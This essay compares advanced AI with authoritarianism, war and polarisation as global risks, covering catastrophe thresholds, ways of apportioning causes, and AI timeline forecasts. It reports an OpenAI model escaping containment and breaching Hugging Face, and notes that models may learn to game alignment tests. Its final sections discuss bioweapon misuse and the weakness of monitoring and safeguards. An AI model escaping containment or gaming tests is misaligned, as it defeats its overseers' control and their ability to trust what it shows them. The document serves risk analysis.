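# Is advanced AI the dominant global risk? AI compared with authoritarianism, conflict and polarisation

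## The four risks and the terms used to compare them

Global risk research studies dangers that could harm people worldwide or cut humanity's future short. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of its main subjects, and some researchers rank AI above every other danger. Others rank an older threat first, whether authoritarian government, war, or the political polarisation that leaves countries unable to act together. Part of the dispute is about facts, but a good part comes from people using the same words for outcomes of very different size.

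How risks are ranked affects which ones the public hears about. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists five of the biggest risks facing humanity: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI, which it includes only as a tool of military decision-making. It leaves out authoritarian rule and polarisation. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a news story from July, reported a ranking made up entirely of risks from AI. The ranking came from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists. They justify ranking risks partly on the grounds that resources for managing them are finite, and they cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises setting priorities by the damage a danger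 would do, weighted by the chance that it happens. Anyone who follows that rule using a mistaken ranking will put money into the wrong risks.

The definition of "systemic risk" also has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose AI models carry this risk, but a danger outside the Act's definition does not trigger those duties, however grave it is.

### Four unlike things

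*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and its expected harm, meaning its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. The dangers compared here do not all fit the same use. A war is an unwanted event, while AI is a technology, so it can at most cause such events. Authoritarian rule is a condition, and polarisation is a change that usually takes years.

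Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, is the outcome that most worries AI researchers. At its worst, it would end in human extinction or permanent subjection. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add two other ways AI could cause disaster. People may misuse it deliberately, for example to design a pathogen, or its spread through the economy may concentrate power in a few hands without anyone planning it. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "decisive" if it comes as one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than any human. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, smaller disruptions to markets, elections and public trust weaken a society's ability to recover, until a modest shock causes it to collapse. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*,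 similarly analyses sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

By December 2026, such worries concern products that companies already run. The leading systems are general-purpose models, which handle many unrelated tasks and, with access to tools, can act on computer networks as well as answer questions. Anthropic, one of the main developers, voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos. Some of the forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) read that decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios reported that an OpenAI model broke out of its containment in July and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. The breach was not a catastrophe, but developers are still building more capable systems.

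Authoritarian rule, by contrast, is old and common. The Economist Intelligence Unit's yearly Democracy Index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The worst outcome must therefore be something more than the existence of such governments, namely a regime, probably a worldwide one, that nobody can ever remove. Grey and Segerie count "a stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among the existential outcomes that AI could bring about, which makes it hard to treat AI and authoritarianism as separate risks.

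Armed conflict is the easiest of the four to recognise because wars have dates and death tolls. The worst case is a nuclear war between great powers, perhaps also involving biological weapons, that kills a large part of humanity and wrecks the institutions the survivors depend on.

Political polarisation means that the political camps within a country grow further apart in their opinions, more hostile to one another, or both. Its worst outcome is harder to name, because polarisation does not kill people directly. Members of a society might stop accepting any common source of facts or any election result. If that society then fell into civil war or dictatorship, the harm would count at least partly under another risk on the list.

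### The terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does enormous harm worldwide. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people, is a standard example. Writers disagree about how much harm is enough. Chin sets the threshold at roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie set it at about 10% of the world's population, but they count people *affected*, so mass unemployment can qualify as well as mass death. The Global Challenges Foundation's definition covers a "possible event or process", so it includes slow dangers that have no single date. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

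Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which much of the later literature builds on, sorts the possible outcomes into four classes. Humanity may die out, or it may survive but stagnate permanently, well short of the technology it could have developed. It may also reach that level of technology in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it without such flaws and later ruin its prospects. An AI takeover that killed everyone would belong to the first class. The other three don't require everyone to die, and billions of people could go on living under conditions that never improve.

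Systemic risk is the chance that failures spread through connected systems until a whole system stops working. The United Nations disaster-risk office, in UNDRR's *Systemic risks, the Sendai Framework and the 2030 Agenda*, gives the Bangkok floods of 2011 as an example. Factories in and around the city made components that manufacturers in Japan and elsewhere could not do without. When the water cut off their power and their premises, production stalled far from the flood. (Where crises in several global systems become entangled and make one another worse, the usual word is polycrisis.)

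The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk much more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A disaster researcher would call a war that brought down the world's banks a systemic risk, but a lawyer applying the Act would not. Rival dangers can still count as consequences of AI. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks that AI models could pose.

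A risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of a catastrophe, or weakens the response to it, without being a catastrophe itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and illustrate it with a war between great powers. Such a war might not threaten humanity's survival directly, but it could push the combatants to use weapons of mass destruction or to fund the invention of worse ones. They argue that AI can be a risk factor too, even with the abilities it had in 2022, for example by feeding an arms race between states. AI can therefore appear twice in the same comparison, as a possible cause of catastrophe and as something that makes the other causes more likely.

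Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, that has become practically impossible to reverse. Bostrom gives the example of a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Lock-in could turn an ordinary political evil into an existential one, so much of the case for taking authoritarianism as seriously as AI depends on how likely one thinks lock-in is.

That likelihood is an example of deep uncertainty. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

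- the right conceptual model, that is, how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

These problems are minor for an insurer pricing car accidents, who can use past accidents to build a model and estimate the odds. Advanced AI raises all of them at once. Researchers disagree about whether capable systems will tend to seek power, how probable a disaster is if they do, and how much weight to give the interests of unborn generations. More data would help with some of this, but it would not settle the disagreement about values.

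### Three thresholds

Current work on these risks uses at least three thresholds for a disaster of the relevant size, and they are very far apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Bostrom's criterion is whether humanity permanently loses its prospects, with no numerical threshold.

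| | More than 10% of people die within five years | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible damage | Permanent loss of humanity's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Only if AI kills on that scale; a takeover that leaves people alive falls outside | Yes, by many routes, including a sufficiently costly cyberattack | Yes, if humanity dies out or loses control for good |
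| Authoritarian rule | Only through mass killing or famine | Worldwide lock-in qualifies; a takeover in one country does not qualify by itself | Yes, if nobody can ever remove the regime |
| Armed conflict | Only a very large nuclear or biological war | Most major wars | Only if the survivors never recover |
| Political polarisation | Not by itself | Yes, if it ends in the breakdown of society | Not by itself, though it may be a risk factor |

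The 10% threshold is so high that nothing in the twentieth century would meet it, which is odd if the purpose is to learn from the record of wars and dictatorships. Even if the 1918 pandemic killed 100 million people, that was only about one person in eighteen at the time. Bostrom points out that the pandemic, the Holocaust and both world wars are barely visible on a graph of world population. The five-year window also excludes slow harm. A decline that killed a tenth of humanity evenly over forty years would not qualify, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative path could easily take that form.

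At one million deaths the bar is hundreds of times lower, and the financial version is lower still. According to Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about 100 billion dollars, without anything that most people would call a catastrophe. (Whether steady losses of this sort should count as one harm is a further question.)

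The intangible part matters more for authoritarianism and polarisation, because it lets them qualify without a single death. MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the survey, publishes the full severity scale the specialists used, which has five levels across ten kinds of harm. "Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" is at level four, "severe". Level five, "catastrophic", includes "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and a range from societal breakdown to a "global breakdown of truth and trust". Raters had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm. A single financial crash and the end of democracy everywhere carry the same label. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.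 That seems right, if anything too cautious, and it means we can't infer from a high probability under this threshold what sort of disaster the raters were imagining.

Switching from the 10% threshold to the permanence threshold can reverse the order of the risks. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Parfit believed that most people see the largest gap between peace and the first war. He thought the gap between the two wars was much larger, because only the second destroys all the history that might have followed. Both wars count equally under the 10% threshold. Under the permanence threshold, the war with survivors counts only if they never rebuild. Bostrom thinks a collapsed civilisation might well recover in time, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs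 to explain why it would not. A worldwide dictatorship that kills few people but lasts for ever would fully meet the permanence threshold without meeting the 10% threshold.

Polarisation by itself counts as a catastrophe only under the threshold that includes intangible damage. Someone who considers it one of the gravest dangers can defend that threshold or argue that polarisation makes war, dictatorship or an AI disaster more likely. The second argument needs evidence about causes, whichever definition of catastrophe is used.

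## What it would mean for one risk to be dominant

Two people can agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and on the probability of each one, and still disagree about which risk is dominant. The word has at least five meanings. Someone may call a risk dominant because:

- it has the greatest expected harm over a stated time horizon, which is the period over which one counts the risk
- it makes up the largest share of total catastrophic risk
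- it does the most to drive up the other risks
- it is the most urgent, in that waiting to deal with it costs the most
- it offers the best use of the next unit of effort, say the next million dollars or the next researcher

A single risk could come first on all five counts, but an argument for one of them does not carry over to the others.

### When the meanings diverge

A risk's share of the chance of a catastrophe can differ from its share of the expected harm, because some catastrophes are far worse than others. Suppose a catastrophe is any event that kills at least one million people, and that over the next decade there is a 10% chance of a war that kills one million and a 0.5% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills one billion. War then makes up about 95% of the chance of a catastrophe, but the pandemic makes up about 98% of the expected deaths. A risk's "share" is therefore ambiguous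 unless it is specified as a share of the events or of the harm.

A driver of other risks may matter more than any one of them, even if it does little harm directly. Suppose war, AI and engineered pandemics each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe, and that each risk would be 2% without political polarisation. Removing polarisation would reduce the total risk by about 6 percentage points, while removing any one of the three would reduce it by about 4.

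Toby Ord, who made the idea of a risk factor precise, measures drivers in much this way. He asks how far total existential risk over the coming century would fall if a factor disappeared. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guessed that removing the threat of great-power war would cut the total by about a tenth. He put the total at one in six, so this threat contributes roughly one chance in sixty. That is well below the one in ten he gave for AI, but far above the roughly one in 10,000 he gave for asteroids and all other natural dangers together. Ord complained that people who worry about existential risk tend to see asteroid research, but not peace-making, as part of their cause.

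The importance of a driver also depends on the size of the risks it increases. Ord suggested that the strain of climate change on governments might raise the biggest risks, such as AI, by a tenth. That would add one percentage point to a 10% risk, but only 0.001 percentage points to a 0.01% risk. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have more reason than others to care about whatever increases the risk from AI, including hostile governments and divided electorates.

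The best use of additional effort can differ from all of these. Ord thought engineered pandemics about a third as likely as AI to end humanity's prospects. Yet in 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. A fifth employee there would quite plausibly have done more good than one more researcher in a larger field, even if AI was the larger danger. People usually try to estimate the value of additional effort by considering a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Ord similarly warned that a driver of risk may be very large, but if nearly everything people do affects it, one person's contribution will be tiny.

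Some writers go further and deny that existential risk should always come first, even for people who care mainly about the distant future. Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle is that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of altruists who give every period of history the same weight. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the principle because many actions can improve the long-run future in other ways. An exclusive focus would make sense if the likely futures were sharply divided in value, with little in between. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses an economic result that supports the same conclusion. In standard models of fertility, a shock that cuts population and capital in the same proportion leaves the population permanently smaller by that proportion. Preventing such a shock therefore has lasting value too, so preventing extinction could be as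 valuable as its advocates believe and still not be the most cost-effective option.

### Recurring and transitional risks

Some dangers are present every year, while others are concentrated in a single transition from one state of the world to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to Bostrom, who called them state risks and step risks. An asteroid strike is a state risk, and one is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk does not generally grow with the time the transition takes. The usual example is the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people.

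An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic war is 0.2% every year, indefinitely. Suppose AI carries a total risk of 5%, spread evenly over the next 15 years, and no risk after that. The chance of avoiding war for *n* years is 0.998ⁿ, so the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. For AI, a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 15 years works out at about 99.66% for each year.

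| Years counted | Chance of catastrophic war | Chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 26 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 5.0% |

Over ten years, AI is the larger risk by a wide margin. Over periods longer than about 26 years, war is the larger risk, and over a century it is more than three times as likely. Two people who accept every number in the table can therefore disagree about which risk is larger if one is thinking about the next decade and the other about the next century.

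The date when war overtakes AI as the larger risk rests on the assumption that the two catastrophes would be equally bad, because the table compares only their probabilities. If the AI catastrophe were twice as bad, war would need a cumulative chance of 10% to match its expected harm, which would take about 53 years. If AI threatened extinction and war did not, someone who gives great weight to future generations might conclude that war never becomes the larger risk.

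Which risk is dominant also depends on the threshold for counting an event as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a one-in-three chance of a new great-power war in roughly 30 years, which is about 1.3% a year if the rate is steady. At that rate, war would rank above AI from the first year. But according to the same article, the next such war would probably cause fewer than a million casualties, so most of that 1.3% does not belong in a table of catastrophes.

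The yearly rate of war won't stay constant either. In a later update to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord describes a heightened chance of nuclear war. He also separates risks that people have raised or lowered from risks that turned out to have been higher or lower all along. Both change the number in the table, but only the first is a change in the danger itself.

A larger objection is that the two risks are not independent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a superintelligent AI that reliably did what people wanted would be powerful enough to eliminate all further existential risks. If that is right, and such a system arrived in year 15, the risk of war would stop growing at about 3%. AI would then be the larger risk over every horizon, even with the yearly figures unchanged. The table's century-long ranking therefore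 assumes that AI does little to prevent war even if it goes well, and there is little evidence for or against that assumption.

AI may also not belong wholly in the transitional column. Loss of control to a new kind of system fits there well enough. Deliberate misuse seems more like war, since in every year that people have access to capable systems, some of them will want to design a pathogen. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe also fits less well because it is gradual. If an AI risk of even 0.1% a year continued after the transition, the cumulative risk from AI would keep rising, and the cumulative risk from war would take about 36 years to overtake it.

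Urgency is also a separate matter. If a programme could abolish either danger completely, but only from year 15 onwards, using it against war would still remove about 15 of the century's 18 points of risk. Using it against AI would remove nothing, because by then the danger would be over or the catastrophe would have happened. So AI is the more urgent risk in this example, even over the full century, where war is the larger one. Acting early also helps with recurring risks, since each year of exposure adds to the total, but a late start loses only part of the benefit.

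A risk can be urgent even if some of the work on it should wait. In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that some work on existential risk is worth more if done early and some is worth more if done late. The tasks Ord wanted to encourage early included setting the direction of a field and helping it grow.

It also doesn't follow that the transition itself should come quickly or slowly. McAleese treats the timing as a trade-off, in which a year's delay gives researchers another year to make AI safe but leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers for another year. McAleese guessed that the extra year would lower AI risk by about one percentage point, which made delay worthwhile unless the other dangers added more than that. In the invented example, war adds about 0.2 points a year. Delay is therefore worthwhile there if it lowers AI risk by more than 0.2 points, assuming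 that safe AI would end war. McAleese's conclusion about delay depends on the one-point figure, which is a rough guess from 2022.

High estimates of danger can weaken the case for acting, as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows for a range of models. If humanity faces a 20% chance of destruction in every century, it will last about five centuries on average, so surviving this one adds only a few more. With a 1% chance, the average is a hundred centuries. Preventing a catastrophe is worth most if the danger is high now and will be low afterwards, which is what "time of perils" means. The argument for putting AI first is therefore stronger for those who see AI as a transitional risk that leads to a safer period than for those who expect one dangerous technology after another.

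### Counting a catastrophe with several causes

All these calculations count each catastrophe under a single cause. Real catastrophes have several causes, so the share attributed to any one of them depends on the counting method.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over some period depends on two conditions, great-power hostility and rapid AI development. These figures are again invented:

| | Without rapid AI | With rapid AI |
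|---|---|---|
| Without great-power hostility | 1% | 5% |
| With great-power hostility | 3% | 15% |

The world has both rapid AI and hostility, so it faces a 15% risk. Removing rapid AI would cut the risk by 80%, to 3%. Removing hostility would cut it by 67%, to 5%. The two cuts add up to 147% of the risk, which looks like a mistake.

Epidemiologists faced the same puzzle with cancer. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, trace much of the modern discussion to Kenneth Rothman's paper *Causes* (1976). In Rothman's model, a disease occurs when a full set of conditions, called a "sufficient cause", is in place. Each condition in the set is a "component cause". *The causal pie model* illustrates this with household lighting, which needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, the room is dark, so each is 100% responsible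 for the light, and together they account for 500%.

The conditions need not operate at the same time. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a person whose balance is damaged by a head injury and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both caused the fracture. Hostility that drives governments to build dangerous weapons now could combine in the same way with an AI failure in twenty years.

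The standard measure of a cause's part in a disease is its attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if the cause had always been absent. In a hypothetical example from Rothman and Greenland, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 cases in 12, or 75%, and drinking for 8 in 12, or 67%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases need both habits and are counted under each.

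The AI example works the same way. On its simplest reading, 15 of 100 possible futures with both rapid AI and hostility end in catastrophe. One of those 15 would have done so without either condition, four needed only rapid AI, and two needed only hostility. The other eight needed both, so they count towards both AI's 80% and hostility's 67%.

So nobody can work out the importance of one risk by subtracting the others. Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s paper that blamed workplace exposures for as much as 40% of cancers. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left far less than 40% to be explained. The estimate may well have been too high, but that reply was fallacious, because attributable fractions have no upper limit on their sum. It would be the same error to argue that if AI accounts for 80% of a risk, great-power hostility can account for at most 20%.

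The conditions a person takes as fixed also affect which cause they notice. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow shanks only if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only this breed but varies the feed will think it comes from diet. In the AI example, an engineer who takes hostile governments as given sees rapid AI raise the risk from 3% to 15%, while a diplomat who takes rapid AI as given sees hostility raise it from 5% to 15%. Both read the table correctly, and each may conclude that their own subject is the main problem.

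### Shares that add up

The Shapley rule, from game theory, avoids the double counting. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds to the risk, taken over every possible order of adding the causes. Rapid AI adds 4 points if it comes first (from 1% to 5%) and 12 if it comes after hostility (from 3% to 15%), so its share is 8 points. Hostility adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 6. Together with the initial 1 point, these shares add up to the full 15.

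In epidemiology, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) builds on a method that Eide and Gefeller published in 1995. The method removes risk factors one after another and averages each factor's effect over all the orders of removal. For ten causes of stroke, in data from 32 countries, these averages added up to 88.6% of strokes, including 23.0% for high blood pressure and 19.5% for physical inactivity. The figure for inactivity includes its indirect effects through blood pressure and other factors. Without such indirect effects, it fell to 16.5%.

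Indirect effects could matter far more for AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think a race to develop AI could make great powers hostile to one another. In the extreme case where hostility existed only because of that race, removing rapid AI would also remove the hostility, and the risk would fall from 15% to 1%. AI's attributable fraction would then be 93%. If instead governments were rushing AI only because they were already hostile, the 93% would be attributable to hostility. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total along the causal sequence in cases like this, but this requires establishing the sequence first.

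Splitting the joint part equally is one of several possible conventions. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, apply several to a worker who smoked, breathed asbestos and developed lung cancer. In their data, the risk is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. When they split the joint cases equally, smoking bears 51.8% of the responsibility and asbestos 45.6%. Applied to the AI example, their formula gives the same 8 and 6 points as the Shapley rule. When they instead treat an employer's negligence as more blameworthy than smoking, asbestos becomes the leading cause on the same data, with at least 56% of the responsibility to at most 42% for smoking.

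Luo and colleagues assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease. That is reasonable for asbestos but doubtful for AI, which might prevent some wars or pandemics as well as cause others. They also show that if the joint effect of two causes is divided equally between them, the cause that is more dangerous alone always gets the larger share. The size of the joint effect therefore doesn't change whether AI or hostility ranks first. With three or more causes, even the ranking can depend on the rule for dividing joint effects. Suppose a regional war adds 5 points to the risk on its own, while rapid AI and polarisation add 6 points together and nothing separately. Removing either AI or polarisation prevents 6 points of risk and removing the war prevents 5, so the war ranks last. But the Shapley rule divides the 6 points equally between AI and polarisation, so the war ranks first with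 5 points to their 3 each.

### Which rule to use

The attributable fraction suits a decision about removing one cause while everything else stays the same. It is also the natural measure of a driver, and gives the share of risk that would disappear if Ord's imaginary button removed that driver. The fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%, so they can't be used as the slices of a pie chart.

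A government that plans to deal with several causes in turn needs to know how much risk each step removes in that order, as *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* notes for health programmes. If diplomacy has already ended the hostility, slowing AI removes 4 points, and a budget based on 12 would be badly wrong.

The Shapley rule is useful for a claim that AI makes up some share of total risk, because its shares add up and don't depend on the order in which causes are considered. Its weakness is that the shares don't describe the result of any action. Rapid AI's share is 8 points, but removing it lowers the risk by either 12 points or 4. Rothman and Greenland would go further, since they believe there is "no reasonable way" to divide the causation of yellow shanks between genes and diet. That seems right if the division is supposed to be a fact about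 nature, but using it as an agreed convention does no harm, provided that people state the rule along with the number.

Courts need a different kind of answer because they must assign liability for harm that has already happened. Luo and colleagues recount that in *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), exposure at work had raised the risk of a cancer by only about 18%, but the UK Supreme Court still held the exposure fully responsible because it had "materially increased the risk". Weighting causes by blame makes sense in court, but it would be out of place in a forecast, where a reader wants to know what is likely to happen.

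All of these rules depend on a clear definition of removing a cause. Ferguson and colleagues point out that there are many ways to give a population a healthy diet, each of which might have a different effect on strokes. Similarly, "removing rapid AI" might mean a ban, a slower pace or much stricter testing, and there is no reason to expect each to reduce the risk to the same 3%. Complete removal is also rarely possible. The next million dollars might reduce hostility slightly or make AI slightly safer, and comparing these options requires knowing how much the money would change each one, which the four percentages in the table can't show.

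## The argument that AI is the largest risk, premise by premise

The usual argument for ranking AI above every other danger has four premises:

1. AI that outperforms the best experts in most fields is likely to arrive soon.
2. Such AI could cause a global catastrophe, through loss of control, deliberate misuse or the gradual displacement of people from decisions.
3. The result could be irreversible.
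4. No rival risk combines a comparable probability with comparable permanence.

Someone who accepts all four premises can still think that war is more likely than AI to kill a million people, or that dictatorships do more harm today. Another risk refutes the fourth premise only if it comes close to AI on both counts. The argument's weak point is the word "could" in the second and third premises. Those premises would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 50%, but a 50% chance would be a much stronger reason for putting AI first.

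### When AI might outperform the experts

The AI Futures Project became widely known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress runs out of human control within a few years. Its latest timelines are among the shortest that any group has published in detail. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. This forecast assumes that companies do not deliberately slow down by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is the forecast the first premise depends on.

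These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, a research group that assesses the dangers of AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave a chance of under 4% that such a large speed-up would happen by November.

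They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
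| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model that assumes AI research feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's reports about itself or on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together. Outsiders can't check much of that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

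The group's forecasting record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario therefore overestimated progress, while the August model apparently underestimated it. Errors in both directions are a reason for wide uncertainty, but they don't show that the group always predicts events too early.

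Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put Kokotajlo in conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median estimate for full automation is 2040. They disagree mostly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. This produces better AI researchers, who find further efficiencies. As Erdil describes it, the loop might deliver about ten years of progress in six months.

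A simple model shows why people can disagree so much about this loop. Suppose every doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of software efficiency, and AI research capacity grows in step with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that takes 6, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress keeps slowing. Because *r* is hard to measure, people can hold moderately different estimates of it and reach opposite forecasts.

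Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence in a long explosion and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He answers the objection that current systems need far more data than people do by saying that such limitations will disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates. His answer is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that progress will accelerate.

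Everyday experience with AI is weak evidence for either side. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader who used AI daily at work and saw nothing like the predicted transformation. Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all white-collar work, but still expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. The question is whether AI can speed up the research that would remove those limitations, which an accountant or a lawyer is not well placed to see.

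The first premise is therefore plausible if "soon" means within a couple of decades, but heavily disputed if it means by 2028. Over a century, the gap between 2027 and 2040 hardly affects the chance that such AI arrives at all, but it has a much larger effect on how long people have to prepare.

### Loss of control and misuse

AI developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well. The model might learn to do what people want or only to appear to, and both can earn the same score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from tests of alignment (how closely a model's aims match what people intend), but training may only have taught the models to game the tests.

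Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In his interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the hope is largely that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his position as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That estimate does not cover the case in which they pause some of this work, as Christiano wants.

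A model can be misused even if it has no hidden aims. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord argues that very few people want to release a catastrophic bioweapon, but that language models increase the number of people who could make one, and so the chance that one of them wants to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company has blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Blocking depends on the filters being on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month period, ending in April 2026, when they were off for contractor chats.

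The most direct evidence against alarm about loss of control comes from the assessment of existing models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It argues mainly that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds of misalignment. If the severe kind did exist, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

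In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

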